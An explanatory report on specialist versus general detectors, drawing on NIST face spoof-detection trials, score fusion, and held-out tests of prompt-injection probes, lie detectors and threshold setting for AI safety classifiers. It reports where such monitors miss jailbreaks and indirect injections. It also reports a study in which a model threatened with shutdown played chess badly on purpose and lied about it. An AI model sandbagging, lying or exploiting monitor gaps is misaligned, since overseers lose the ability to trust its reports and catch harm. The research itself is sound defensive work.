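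A product's evasion and impersonation detectors can have very different targets. The evasion function of Rank One Computing's rankone-000 caught all 1,209 images of people in protective masks but missed 99.6% of the photo attacks. When looking for impersonation, the same product missed 34% of those photos. The developer probably built the evasion function to find covered faces, although the task was supposed to include every kind of evasion. Onfido and Kasikorn Labs each seem to have used one detector for both tasks, because each company's error rates on the shared images were the same in both.

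Evasion is the broader target, since it includes impersonation as well as disguise, so the results fit the idea of task interference. But developers may have put less work into evasion, which only a third of the algorithms attempted. NIST didn't look at how developers trained their software, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The gap also looks larger at a 1% false-alarm rate than at slightly more lenient settings. The table gives both of NIST's measures for cyberlink-002.

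| Attack | Task | Misses at 1% false alarms | False alarms at 1% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone mask | Impersonation | 1% | 0.7% |
| Silicone mask | Evasion | 60% | 4.1% |
| Photo | Impersonation | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Photo | Evasion | 51% | 6.7% |
| Type 4 | Impersonation | 13% | 20.7% |
| Type 4 | Evasion | 63% | 44.6% |

The evasion function missed 60% of silicone mask attacks when it was limited to flagging 1% of genuine people, but only 1% of attacks when that limit was raised to about 4%. It could therefore distinguish most genuine faces from silicone masks, although it scored a small group of genuine photos as highly as the attacks. Type 4 attacks were much harder for it to detect, and catching 99% of them would have required flagging nearly half of all genuine people.

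### Adding four scores together

If different detectors have different weaknesses, a combination should have fewer gaps. Ngan and colleagues tested this with fusion, which means combining the scores of several detectors into one decision. They used the simplest method, the sum rule:

$$s_{\text{fused}}(x)=\sum_{a=1}^{4}s_a(x)$$

Here $s_a(x)$ is the score that algorithm $a$ gives to image $x$. They then set a new threshold on the sum. For impersonation, they combined cyberlink-002, idrnd-001, kakao-001 and stcon-001. For evasion, they combined aware-001, cyberlink-002, kakao-001 and onfido-000. The table compares each sum with the best single algorithm for that type of attack, again at a 1% false-alarm rate.

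| Attack | Impersonation: best single | Impersonation: sum of four | Evasion: best single | Evasion: sum of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 7% | 0.4% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Type 2 | not tested | not tested | 12% | 1% |
| Silicone mask (Type 3) | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 10% | 62% | 26% |
| Type 5 | not tested | not tested | 0% | 4% |
| Protective mask (Type 6) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
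| Type 7 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Photo (Type 8) | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Photo, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| Type 9 | not tested | not tested | 5.2% | 0.3% |

Fusion matched or beat the best single algorithm on every impersonation attack. This is a demanding comparison, because the best algorithm changes from attack to attack and an operator would have to choose one. On Type 1, fusion reduced the number of missed images from about 80 to 4 or 5 out of 1,119. The worst miss rate for the impersonation combination was 10%, compared with 42% for idrnd-001, the single algorithm with the lowest worst-case miss rate.

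The combination also required more computation. On NIST's machines, the four impersonation algorithms had median run times of 2.0 to 3.7 seconds per image, or about 11 seconds in total if run one after another. Running them in parallel would save time but not computation.

### When the sum overrules a specialist

In two evasion categories, fusion did worse than the best single algorithm. The sum missed 4% of Type 5 attacks, while kakao-001 alone missed none. It missed 15% of zoomed photos, while the best algorithm missed 6%.

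Suppose, for example, that each of four detectors normally flags an image when its own score is above 0. An operator instead adds the four scores and sets the threshold for the sum at −1.8, which 1% of genuine images exceed.

| Image | Four scores | Sum | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine face that confuses one detector | +0.5, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 | −2.2 | No |
| Attack that looks slightly odd to all four | −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | −1.2 | Yes |
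| Attack that only one detector recognises | +1.0, −1.0, −1.0, −1.0 | −2.0 | No |

The first two rows show the benefits of fusion. One detector's mistake no longer causes a false alarm, and weak evidence from all four detectors adds up to an alarm that none would have raised alone. The third row shows the drawback, which is that the other three detectors can outweigh a specialist that is both confident and correct. The sum rule cannot distinguish this case from the first row, because in both a single detector disagrees with the rest.

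Type 5 closely resembles the third row. Of the four algorithms in the evasion combination, kakao-001 missed none of these attacks, while cyberlink-002 missed 34%, onfido-000 82% and aware-001 100%. NIST describes Type 5 as an attack that only one developer could detect well. The sum still caught 96%, which is quite impressive, and missed about ten of the 256 images.

The loss is clearer on zoomed photos. Onfido-000 missed 7% of them and kakao-001 missed 12%, but the other two algorithms each missed at least 90%, and the sum did worse than either of the two good algorithms alone. NIST left the best single algorithm, onfido-001, out of this combination, which explains part of the gap. In the impersonation combination, only cyberlink-002 was weak on zoomed photos, and the sum missed none. So the sum rule worked with one weak member out of four but not with two.

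At a 1% false-alarm rate, aware-001 missed every attack of every type because it failed to process 3.5% of the genuine photos, and NIST counts any failure as a detected attack. Its false-alarm rate therefore couldn't get down to 1% unless it flagged nothing. But when NIST set thresholds to miss only 1% of Type 4 attacks, aware-001 had the fewest false alarms of the 27 evasion algorithms, at 19%. It probably helped the combination on Type 4, where fusion cut misses from 62% to 26%. It was useless on zoomed photos, where it would have had to flag 99% of genuine people to catch 99% of attacks.

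An operator worried about dilution could act on an alarm from any one detector, which would preserve kakao-001's success on Type 5 but add false alarms. The operator could also give more weight to better detectors, or use a router to choose a detector for each image. NIST tried only the plain sum, as a proof of concept, so the sum's two failures aren't evidence against combining detectors in general.

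### The limits of NIST's evidence

NIST didn't ask developers whether they had built a specialist or a general detector. They all knew the test would cover several unnamed attacks, so most probably tried to cover as many as they could. The unevenness is therefore good evidence that a detector meant to be broad can have large gaps. It is much weaker evidence about whether narrow training would have produced better detectors, because nobody trained narrow and broad versions of the same algorithm and compared them.

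The fusion results probably overstate the combination's performance somewhat, because NIST tested it on the same images it had used to identify the top-performing algorithms. Luck with individual images can't explain much of the gain, since most of the image sets are large and the improvement on Type 1 is far outside the margin of error. The choice of attacks matters more, because NIST already knew that these algorithms had strengths on these nine types. The results therefore don't show how well the same combination would handle a tenth type.

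The trial also left out many of the ways people attack and defend real systems. It excluded fake images and videos fed straight into the software, as well as detectors that use extra sensors or ask the user to do something. The people in the images were cooperative and roughly centred, with neutral expressions. A later competition, the *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025), included some of what was missing. It had 14 physical and 40 digital kinds of attack, so a single detector would have to cover a much wider range than in NIST's trial.

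The error rates are also over three years old, and the US Department of Homeland Security has run newer tests. In *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (2025), Patrick Grother, a researcher on the 2023 trial, said NIST planned to restart its spoof-detection testing later in 2025 with new datasets. The individual scores may therefore poorly reflect how these companies' current products perform.

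### From faces to text

The percentages don't transfer to AI safety classifiers. NIST allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%, while Anthropic's final two-stage system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. A stricter threshold never reduces misses, and it can add many more for some kinds of attack than for others. A text classifier whose coverage looks uniform at a 1% false-alarm rate could therefore be very uneven at the threshold its operator uses.

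The biometric method of reporting can also be used for safety classifiers. A single miss rate for "harmful prompts" depends on the mix of prompts in the test, just as a biometric detector's overall miss rate depends on the mix of photos and masks. Developers could report separate rates for each subject, language, format and kind of disguise. But text is harder to sort into types. Many conversations in the GuardZoo benchmark fit several categories, so two testers could divide the same attacks differently and disagree about which type a classifier misses most often.

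NIST's zoomed photos also suggest a way to test text classifiers. A tester could take a request that the classifier catches, remove a cue that shouldn't matter, most obviously alarming vocabulary, and check whether the classifier still catches it. Wintermute and colleagues did something similar when they wrote biological threats in plain language, and the commercial filters mostly did badly. The test is harder to run on text because rewording a request can change what it asks for, whereas cropping a fake photo leaves it just as fake. A text classifier also can't safely ignore everything around a suspicious passage, since the rest of the conversation may be the only sign that the request is harmful.

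Fusion needs the most care. NIST's algorithms all tested for spoofing, so a low score from one was some evidence that the image was genuine. But a cybersecurity classifier's low score on a request for nerve agent instructions is no evidence that the request is safe, only that it is unrelated to hacking. If an operator averaged the scores of a chemistry, a biology and a cybersecurity classifier, most dangerous requests would look like Type 5, with one high score pulled down by the low scores of the others.

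Adding scores makes more sense when several detectors target the same harm, as in Anthropic's combination of a probe and a larger classifier. When specialists target different harms, an alarm from any one of them should normally be enough.

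## Whether detectors recognise threats absent from their training

An operator who runs several specialists and acts on any alarm will still miss an attack that is new to all of them. The main hope for general detectors is that training on many harms will teach them what those harms have in common, so that they can recognise new ones. Specialists need some of this ability too, because the threat each one covers keeps changing form.

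### Holding out a whole group

Developers usually test a detector on a random split of their examples, training on most and testing on the rest, so every kind of attack in the test also appears in the training data. A held-out test is harder because the researcher removes a whole group, such as one attack type, dataset or subject, from the training data and then tests on it. The gap between the two results shows how much the detector depended on having seen that group before. In a held-out test, RouteGuard's macro F1 for naming categories fell by more than half on the two sources left out of training.

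In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran both tests on detectors of malicious prompts, which were linear probes on four open language models. The 18 public datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks ranged from plain harmful requests to jailbreaks and indirect injections, instructions that an attacker hides in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. For the held-out test, Fomin trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

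| Model under the probe | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop is about 8 to 17 points. The Llama probe ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one in 0.4% of pairs on the random split and in 8.8% on held-out datasets, about 20 times as often.

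Some of the drop may come from how Fomin calculated it. The held-out figure pools scores from many separately trained probes, which may not share a scale, and the best threshold varied widely between probes. But an operator would have the same difficulty, since nobody can adjust a threshold for an attack they haven't seen.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the dataset and the underlying model. The Llama probe's accuracy on attempts to extract a password fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when Fomin held that dataset out of training, but on another dataset it fell by only about one point. When Fomin held out the dataset of attacks hidden in tool responses, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of them and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

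The probe also wrongly flagged unfamiliar harmless text. One dataset consists of ordinary business emails from the energy company Enron. The probe flagged 17.4% of these emails when it had trained on none of them, compared with 0.8% of the remaining emails when it had trained on some. Most emails in the other datasets carry hidden attacks, so the probe had probably learned to treat emails as suspicious.

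### Why the random split flatters a detector

To explain this, Fomin first notes that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to name the dataset that a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets are also entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises one of them can label its prompts correctly from that alone. The face detector that seemed to rely on the edge of the photo had a similar weakness.

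To look for such shortcuts, Fomin broke the activations into features that are easier to interpret and checked how much weight the probe gave each feature when one dataset was missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its weight fell below half its usual value or changed sign. By this measure, 28% of the 50 most influential features were shortcuts in the Llama model and 44% in the Gemma model.

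Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop. Deleting all 14 of the Llama shortcuts changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop either, since the gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts.

Seven standard remedies barely changed held-out accuracy, with effects ranging from −1.75 to +0.7 points. One of them, which removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, lowered accuracy overall. It raised accuracy a lot on one set of email attacks but lowered it even more on attacks hidden in tool responses. Apparently some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks, so it is hard to remove that information without making attacks harder to detect.

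### Learning only what is normal

A detector could avoid depending on known attacks by never studying them. One-class detection models only the genuine or harmless items and flags whatever departs from them. If $p(x)$ is the probability density that the model assigns to item $x$, the detector flags $x$ when

$$\log p(x) < T$$

for some threshold $T$. Genuine examples are cheap to collect, and because every attack is new to such a detector, a brand-new one shouldn't be any harder for it than an old one.

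The drawback is that the detector can't distinguish harmless differences from signs of a fake. A different camera, harsh lighting or unusual glasses can make a genuine face look as improbable as a mask. Huang, Chong and colleagues (2025) explain in *SLIP* that one-class detectors learn irrelevant details from their training photos, such as the content of the faces, and then make mistakes in new settings. In one of their tests, five earlier one-class methods wrongly flagged 19% to 37% of genuine faces and missed 21% to 75% of fakes.

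SLIP reduced those rates to 17% and 12%, partly by using written descriptions of faces covered by paper or masks in place of pictures of attacks. So part of the improvement came from giving the detector some information about what attacks look like, which a pure one-class method deliberately leaves out.

In *Learning One Class Representations for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, George and Marcel (2020) compared one-class detectors with ordinary two-class ones on unseen attacks. They used 1,679 videos of genuine people and attacks, recorded in colour, depth, infrared and thermal. In one test, the training data included every kind of attack. Another test held out flat attacks (printed photos and screens), and the hardest held out three-dimensional attacks, such as silicone masks and fake heads. They set each threshold to flag 1% of genuine people in a separate development set. The table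 gives the miss rate, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Detector | All attacks known | Flat attacks held out | 3D attacks held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features, two-class | 5.4% (1.2%) | 0.3% (0.1%) | 66.0% (0.1%) |
| Same features, one-class | 47.7% (1.7%) | 0.0% (0.2%) | 70.8% (1.9%) |
| Neural network, two-class | 0.5% (0%) | 0.0% (1.0%) | 62.0% (0%) |
| Neural network, hybrid | 0.6% (0.1%) | 0.3% (0.6%) | 15.4% (3.9%) |

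The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because only the type of classifier differs. Training without the known attacks made detection much worse when those attacks came back, and it didn't help with the unseen 3D ones. *Client-Specific Anomaly Detection for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2018) describes earlier tests in which one-class detectors could do about as well as two-class ones on new attacks, which is a modest result for a method designed to catch them.

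The hybrid in the last row uses known attacks to learn which features matter, and only then models what is normal. Alongside the usual two-class penalty, George and Marcel gave their network a second one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OC}}=\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}d^2 & \text{if the face is genuine}\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,m-d)^2 & \text{if it is an attack}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the network's representation of a face and the centre of the genuine faces, and $m$ is a margin. The penalty pulls genuine faces into a tight cluster and pushes attacks to a distance of at least $m$ from its centre. It doesn't require attacks to resemble one another, which is sensible, since a paper print and a silicone mask have little in common. A one-class model fitted to the genuine cluster then classifies each face as genuine or an attack.

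The hybrid cut misses on unseen 3D attacks from 62% to 15%, a big improvement even though false alarms rose from zero to 3.9%. But the improvement depended heavily on the extra sensors. Without the thermal camera, the average of the hybrid's two error rates on this test rose from 9.7% to 23.1%.

The advantage was much smaller with ordinary colour video. On another dataset, George and Marcel held out 13 attack types one at a time. On average, the hybrid missed 14.7% of attacks and the two-class network missed 27.6%, but the hybrid also flagged more genuine people, 15.2% compared with 9.6%. When each model's threshold was set to make its two error rates equal, the rate was 12.0% for the hybrid and 13.2% for the two-class network, so most of the hybrid's apparent gain came from a stricter threshold.

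The hybrid was also no better at handling a change of dataset. When it was trained on one colour dataset and tested on the other, its error rose from 12% to 32% in one direction and from 10% to 42% in the other, much like the two-class network's. *Use of in-the-wild images for anomaly detection in face anti-spoofing* (2020) found that adding everyday photos of faces to the training data made a one-class detector much better at ranking images from an unseen dataset, but choosing a threshold that worked on that dataset was still a problem.

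One-class detection would probably be even harder for chatbot conversations, because harmless conversations vary far more than genuine faces do. They include crash logs, Latin homework and crime fiction. A detector that flags whatever is rare would mostly flag people with unusual but innocent interests. It could also miss a dangerous biology question that is worded like a routine one.

### Starting from a broadly trained model

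A large model pretrained on a wide variety of images might already have learned enough to tell a real face from a fake one in any setting. Researchers at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, tested this in two studies in 2026. In *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, Lorenz, George and Marcel fine-tuned 32 pretrained vision encoders, the parts of models that turn an image into a list of numbers, for spoof detection, changing fewer than 1% of each encoder's weights. They trained each encoder on one of four face datasets, then tested it on that dataset and on the other three. The error below is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so 50% is chance.

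| Detector | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder from LLaVA-NeXT | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| InternViT-6B | 0.7% | 39.8% |
| FLIP-MCL, a spoof specialist | 0.7% | 22.9% |
| DeepPixBiS, a spoof specialist | 3.4% | 43.1% |

Light fine-tuning brought error rates below 2% for most of the 32 encoders on the dataset used for training. On the other datasets, error rates ranged from 20% to 43%. Nearly all the attacks in the four datasets are printed photos or screen replays. Differences in cameras, lighting and recording conditions were enough to make the detectors fail on types of attack they had been trained on.

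Lorenz and colleagues also found that even after fine-tuning, the best encoders' internal representations clustered images by dataset rather than by whether the face was genuine. Fomin found something similar with prompts. Lorenz and colleagues kept the threshold from the training dataset, so some of the errors may be due to a badly placed threshold rather than an inability to tell genuine faces from fake ones. Their error measure doesn't separate the two.

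Using a bigger model didn't reliably help. The small CLIP encoder in the table has 90 million parameters and did far better than InternViT-6B, which has over 5 billion. Broad pretraining helped up to a point. The ten best encoders were all pretrained on at least 100 million images, but billions more brought no consistent improvement. The choice of fine-tuning data mattered more. The small CLIP encoder's error on other datasets was about 10% after fine-tuning on one source and about 33% after fine-tuning on another.

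The Idiap researchers also asked nine complete vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to judge the photos without training on spoofs. Their average error rates were between 35% and 50%, close to guessing. This counts against using an off-the-shelf general model as a spoof detector, although the researchers tried only one prompt and compressed the models to save memory.

A companion study by Lorenz, George and Marcel, *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, left 24 encoders unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. InternViT-6B had an error of 1.6% on the dataset used for training and 32.0% on others. Light fine-tuning seems to have helped this encoder on familiar data but hurt it on unfamiliar data, with errors of 0.7% and 39.8%. This isn't a general rule, because a smaller version of InternViT improved on both, and the two studies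 trained their models slightly differently.

### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning could also make a model forget things that would have helped it with new threats. *Trade-offs in Cross-Domain Generalization of Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Biometric Applications* (Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, 2025) measured this with versions of CLIP tuned for three jobs: spoof detection, face recognition and morph detection. A morph is a blend of two people's faces, which might let both of them use the same passport. The results below are for the larger CLIP model.

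| Version of CLIP | Accuracy on 14 general image datasets | Error in spoof detection | Error in morph detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 31.4% | 12.1% |
| Tuned for spoofs | 69.4% | 43.0% | 32.3% |
| Tuned for morphs | 69.3% | 39.1% | 11.9% |
| Tuned for face recognition | 56.7% | 49.3% | 49.7% |

Tuning for spoof detection barely reduced performance on general images such as food, cars and road signs, whereas tuning for face recognition reduced it by 13 points. Chettaoui and colleagues link the difference to the difficulty of the task, since a face recogniser must learn to distinguish 200,000 people and a spoof detector makes only a yes-or-no decision.

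But tuning for spoofs raised the error on the closely related task of detecting morphs, another kind of fake face, from 12% to 32%, even though the detector kept its ability to recognise aircraft. A developer therefore can't use a general benchmark to check whether a tuned detector will still recognise a related threat.

The larger model tuned to detect spoofs was also worse at it than the original CLIP. Training used three datasets and testing used a fourth. Chettaoui and colleagues write that each tuned model does best on its own task, but their figures for the larger model contradict that. The smaller model fits their description much better, with its spoof-detection error falling from 44.0% to 15.6%. With one success and one failure, it's hard to predict what fine-tuning will do on a new dataset.

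### Lie detectors for language models

A monitor that detects when an AI system is lying would be especially valuable if it also worked on kinds of lies that nobody thought to include in its training. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested whether training produces such a monitor.

The researchers built 12 settings that lead open language models to say things they apparently don't believe. They first asked a question neutrally to record the model's belief, then asked it again under some kind of pressure. When they told a model it would be shut down if it played chess too well, it chose a bad move and insisted the move was the best one. In another setting, a model picked an answer because of a star next to it, then gave a different reason. GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case. The collection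 contains about 200,000 labelled examples.

Hopkins and colleagues then trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained on half of the lie types and held out the rest for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data. On the held-out types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting a model without any training.

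A detector that specialises in one type of lie may miss others, and an AI system could easily lie in another way. Training on more varied lies may not produce a general detector either, since combining more datasets didn't improve results on unfamiliar lies. Most of the gain came from the first 400 examples.

Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, did better without any training on lies, scoring 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked for its judgement. However, each model judged its own lies, so the large and small models judged different transcripts.

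The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of them, and the settings include role-play, where a model acting as a company's spokesperson may not be lying in the usual sense. Some of the failure to generalise may therefore come from grouping quite different behaviours together as lying. The researchers also suggest that a model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, in which case training on other lies can't teach it to admit that the star influenced it.

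### Does transfer follow similarity?

The lie detectors did much worse than Martin and Roger's monitor, even though both teams trained a model to give a one-token verdict. Martin and Roger found that training on cyber harm gave 75% of the benefit of training on agent records. A rough equivalent for the lie detectors is the improvement on held-out lies as a share of the improvement on familiar ones. If the untrained score of 0.60 applies to both groups, this share is between

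$$\frac{0.70-0.60}{0.95-0.60}\approx 29\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.75-0.60}{0.95-0.60}\approx 43\%$$

The real share is probably lower, because the trained detectors barely beat prompting on the held-out types.

Hopkins and colleagues attribute their result to surface similarity. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that pretended to be bad at chess, and both involve a false claim of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Fomin's results provide some support. The AdvBench and HarmBench datasets both consist of plain harmful requests and look alike in the models' activations. Accuracy on them averaged 71.1% when Fomin left one at a time out of training, but fell to 44.6% when both were left out.

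However, similarity can't be the whole explanation. Training on cyber conversations helped a lot with agent records, even though the two look quite different. Similar data can also hurt. Detection of one set of email attacks improved by 9.9 points when Fomin removed the other indirect-injection datasets from training.

George and Marcel's results are another problem for the explanation, because similarity is symmetric and the transfer they measured wasn't. A two-class network trained on 3D attacks caught every flat one, but a network trained on flat attacks missed 62% of the 3D ones. The flat attacks were easy to catch because a sheet of paper looks nothing like a face in a depth or thermal image. Transfer therefore depends on how hard the new threat is to detect as well as how closely it resembles the threats in training.

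Transfer probably also depends on whether the training task and the new task require the same judgement, and whether the model can already make it. Detecting cyber harm and detecting agent misbehaviour both require judging whether something harmful is happening. A capable language model can often tell, so training may mainly teach it to give that answer reliably. The various lies have less in common, and a small model may not be able to recognise some of them at all. This explanation fits the results, but none of the studies tested it directly. To know whether a detector will transfer, a developer still has to leave a threat out of training and test the detector on it.

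### Specialists and general detectors on unfamiliar ground

A specialist isn't expected to recognise every threat, so a spoof detector that misses morphs is still working as intended. Specialists also fail on new versions of their own threat, which is stronger evidence against them. In the Idiap researchers' companion study, Lorenz and colleagues trained DeepPixBiS on one dataset of printed photos and replays. It made no errors on that dataset but had error rates of 47% to 61% on the other three.

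Specialist products for language models had a similar problem. Fomin tested two detectors built specifically for prompt injection. ProtectAI's detector caught every attempt to extract a password but only 8% of the indirect injections. Deepset's detector caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

Uneven coverage is a more serious flaw in general detectors, because broad coverage is the reason for using them. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreaks and 27% of indirect injections. Fomin also prompted an ordinary Llama model to act as the judge, and its results depended heavily on the prompt. With a basic prompt, it caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless text. With a prompt to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% of the injections but flagged 19% of harmless text. An operator can't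 know which prompt will work against an attack that doesn't exist yet. These aren't strict held-out tests, since Fomin had no control over what the products were trained on.

Both designs have trouble when the setting changes. The Idiap encoders were all spoof specialists after fine-tuning, and differed mainly in how broad their starting models were. On new datasets, those that began as general models had error rates of 20% to 43%, compared with 23% to 43% for the purpose-built specialists. Fomin's probes covered many kinds of attack, but still flagged one in six ordinary business emails when they hadn't been trained on any from that source. An operator who connects a chatbot to users' email, or replaces the cameras at a border gate, therefore needs to test the detector again, even if attackers haven't changed anything.

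## How false alarms and misses add up

A detector that wrongly flags one in six ordinary emails is useless to almost any operator. Even a tiny false-alarm rate can cause trouble, because a large chatbot probably handles many thousands of harmless requests for every harmful one.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so less than 1% of the flagged requests are harmful.

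This happens because of the base rate, the share of all traffic that is really harmful. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $m$ the miss rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)a}$$

Here $\pi$ is 1 in 100,000. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of flags that are right only to just under 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to nearly 9%. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000.

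Benchmarks usually hide this problem because harmful material is far more common in them than in real traffic. About half of the conversations in GuardZoo are unsafe. On a test set like that, 99.9% of the same detector's flags would be right.

If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the operator would need about 105 full-time reviewers, each of whom would find roughly one harmful request a day. In a cascade, the same false alarms would only use some compute. The operator can't know the base rate, because nobody counts the harmful requests that get through. If 1,000 requests a day were harmful instead of 100, nearly 9% of the flags would be correct.

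### Ten detectors at once

Now suppose the operator runs $k$ specialists on every request and acts on an alarm from any of them. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless requests flagged is

$$1-(1-a)^k$$

Ten specialists that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless traffic will together flag about 1% of it, or 100,000 requests a day. If the system still catches 95 harmful requests a day, it raises about 1,050 false alarms for each one, up from 105 with a single detector. To keep the combined rate at 0.1%, each specialist needs a false alarm rate of about 0.01%, and at that stricter threshold it will usually miss more harmful requests.

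When each specialist covers a different harm, the added false alarms don't come with fewer misses. With ten specialists, a request for help with a nerve agent gets one relevant check and nine irrelevant ones, so its chance of being missed depends almost entirely on the chemical-weapons specialist.

Overlap between the detectors' errors reduces the total. If all ten wrongly flagged exactly the same requests, the total would stay at 0.1%. If half of each detector's false alarms came from a common set of requests that set off all ten, such as violent fiction, and the rest never overlapped, the total would be

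$$0.05\% + 10 \times 0.05\% = 0.55\%$$

Detectors that make mistakes independently have almost the same combined false-alarm rate as detectors whose mistakes never overlap. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, together they flag 1% when their mistakes never overlap and 0.996% when their mistakes are independent. Specialists for unrelated harms probably overlap little, since a biology classifier makes most of its mistakes on biology and a cybersecurity classifier on code. Their false-alarm rates should therefore add up almost in full, which an operator can check by running all the detectors on the same sample of ordinary traffic.

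Overlap matters much more when two detectors look for the same harm and both have to agree. The table shows two detectors with the same error rates as the one above, assuming their misses are independent.

| Rule | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Either can raise the alarm | Nearly 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
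| Both must agree, false alarms independent | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Both must agree, a tenth of false alarms shared | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

When both detectors must agree to raise an alarm, a one-tenth overlap in their false alarms multiplies the total by 100. When either can raise the alarm, the same overlap only cuts the total from 20,000 to 19,000. So an operator who requires agreement needs detectors that make different mistakes, which is why Anthropic paired a probe with a separate classifier.

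### Choosing a threshold by its cost

An operator who could put a cost on each kind of mistake would choose the threshold $T$ that minimises the expected cost per request:

$$\pi\,m(T)\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,a(T)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

This leads to a simple rule for a single request. If $p$ is the probability that the request is harmful, the operator should flag it when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

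If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the operator should flag anything with about a 1 in 10,000 chance or more of being harmful. A specialist for catastrophic harm can therefore be worth running even if it raises thousands of false alarms for every true catch, while an insult detector with that many false alarms per catch should be turned off.

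The rule applies to each additional catch, and averages can be misleading. Suppose that lowering the threshold in the first example raises catches from 95 to 97 and false alarms from 10,000 to 30,000. That is 10,000 more false alarms for each additional catch, although the average across all 97 catches is only about 310.

Severe harms tend to be rare, so they justify flagging on weak evidence only if they are severe enough to offset their rarity. If one request in 100 contains an insult and one in 10 million seeks a nerve agent, missing the nerve agent request has to do about 100,000 times as much harm as missing the insult before equally weak evidence justifies a flag. The difference in harm is probably that large.

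Operators can also easily mistake a classifier's score for $p$. A classifier trained on data that is half harmful might give a request a score of 0.99 that is well calibrated for that data. In live traffic where one request in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence implies a probability of only about 0.1%. Operators therefore have to correct for the base rate or set the threshold using real traffic.

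How much harm each miss or false alarm does is mostly guesswork, though some parts are easier to reason about. A miss does only the harm that the answer adds to what the attacker could do anyway. Anthropic applies this to software vulnerabilities in its detailed account of Fable 5's cybersecurity rules. It wants to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix flaws that many of them can. A false alarm can also reduce safety if it stops a defender from fixing a flaw before an attacker uses it.

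### Border gates and bank accounts

NIST's two settings fit this framework. Ngan and colleagues call their border-gate setting, which limits false alarms to 1%, convenience-focused. They call their bank-account setting, which limits misses to 1%, security-focused. The two settings differ in fraud costs and in base rates, and the base rates can make an enormous difference.

On the attack that NIST calls Type 4, for example, the algorithm cyberlink-002 missed 13% of impostors at the convenience setting and wrongly flagged 20.7% of genuine people at the security setting. Suppose that one in 100,000 travellers at the gate and one in 100 people trying to get into a bank account are impostors, and that every impostor uses this attack. In both places, moving to the security setting would catch 12 more of every 100 impostors. For each additional impostor caught, the gate would stop about 164,000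 more genuine travellers, while the bank would make about 160 more genuine customers try again or prove their identity another way. A bank might accept that to prevent one emptied account, but a border agency probably couldn't accept the queues.

The best detector can also depend on the setting. For six of the ten sets of attack photos in NIST's evasion task, the algorithm with the fewest misses at the convenience setting differed from the one with the fewest false alarms at the security setting.

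Most chatbot traffic resembles the border gate's, with very few attackers. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, a setting close to the bank's, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

### Separate thresholds in a general detector

A general detector can in principle benefit from separate thresholds just as specialists do. The cost rule requires a probability for each harm, which can come from one model or ten. False alarms also add up in the same way, so a general detector with ten categories and a 0.1% false alarm rate in each could flag up to 1% of harmless traffic. A single model's mistakes may overlap more across categories than those of separate specialists, which would lower the total.

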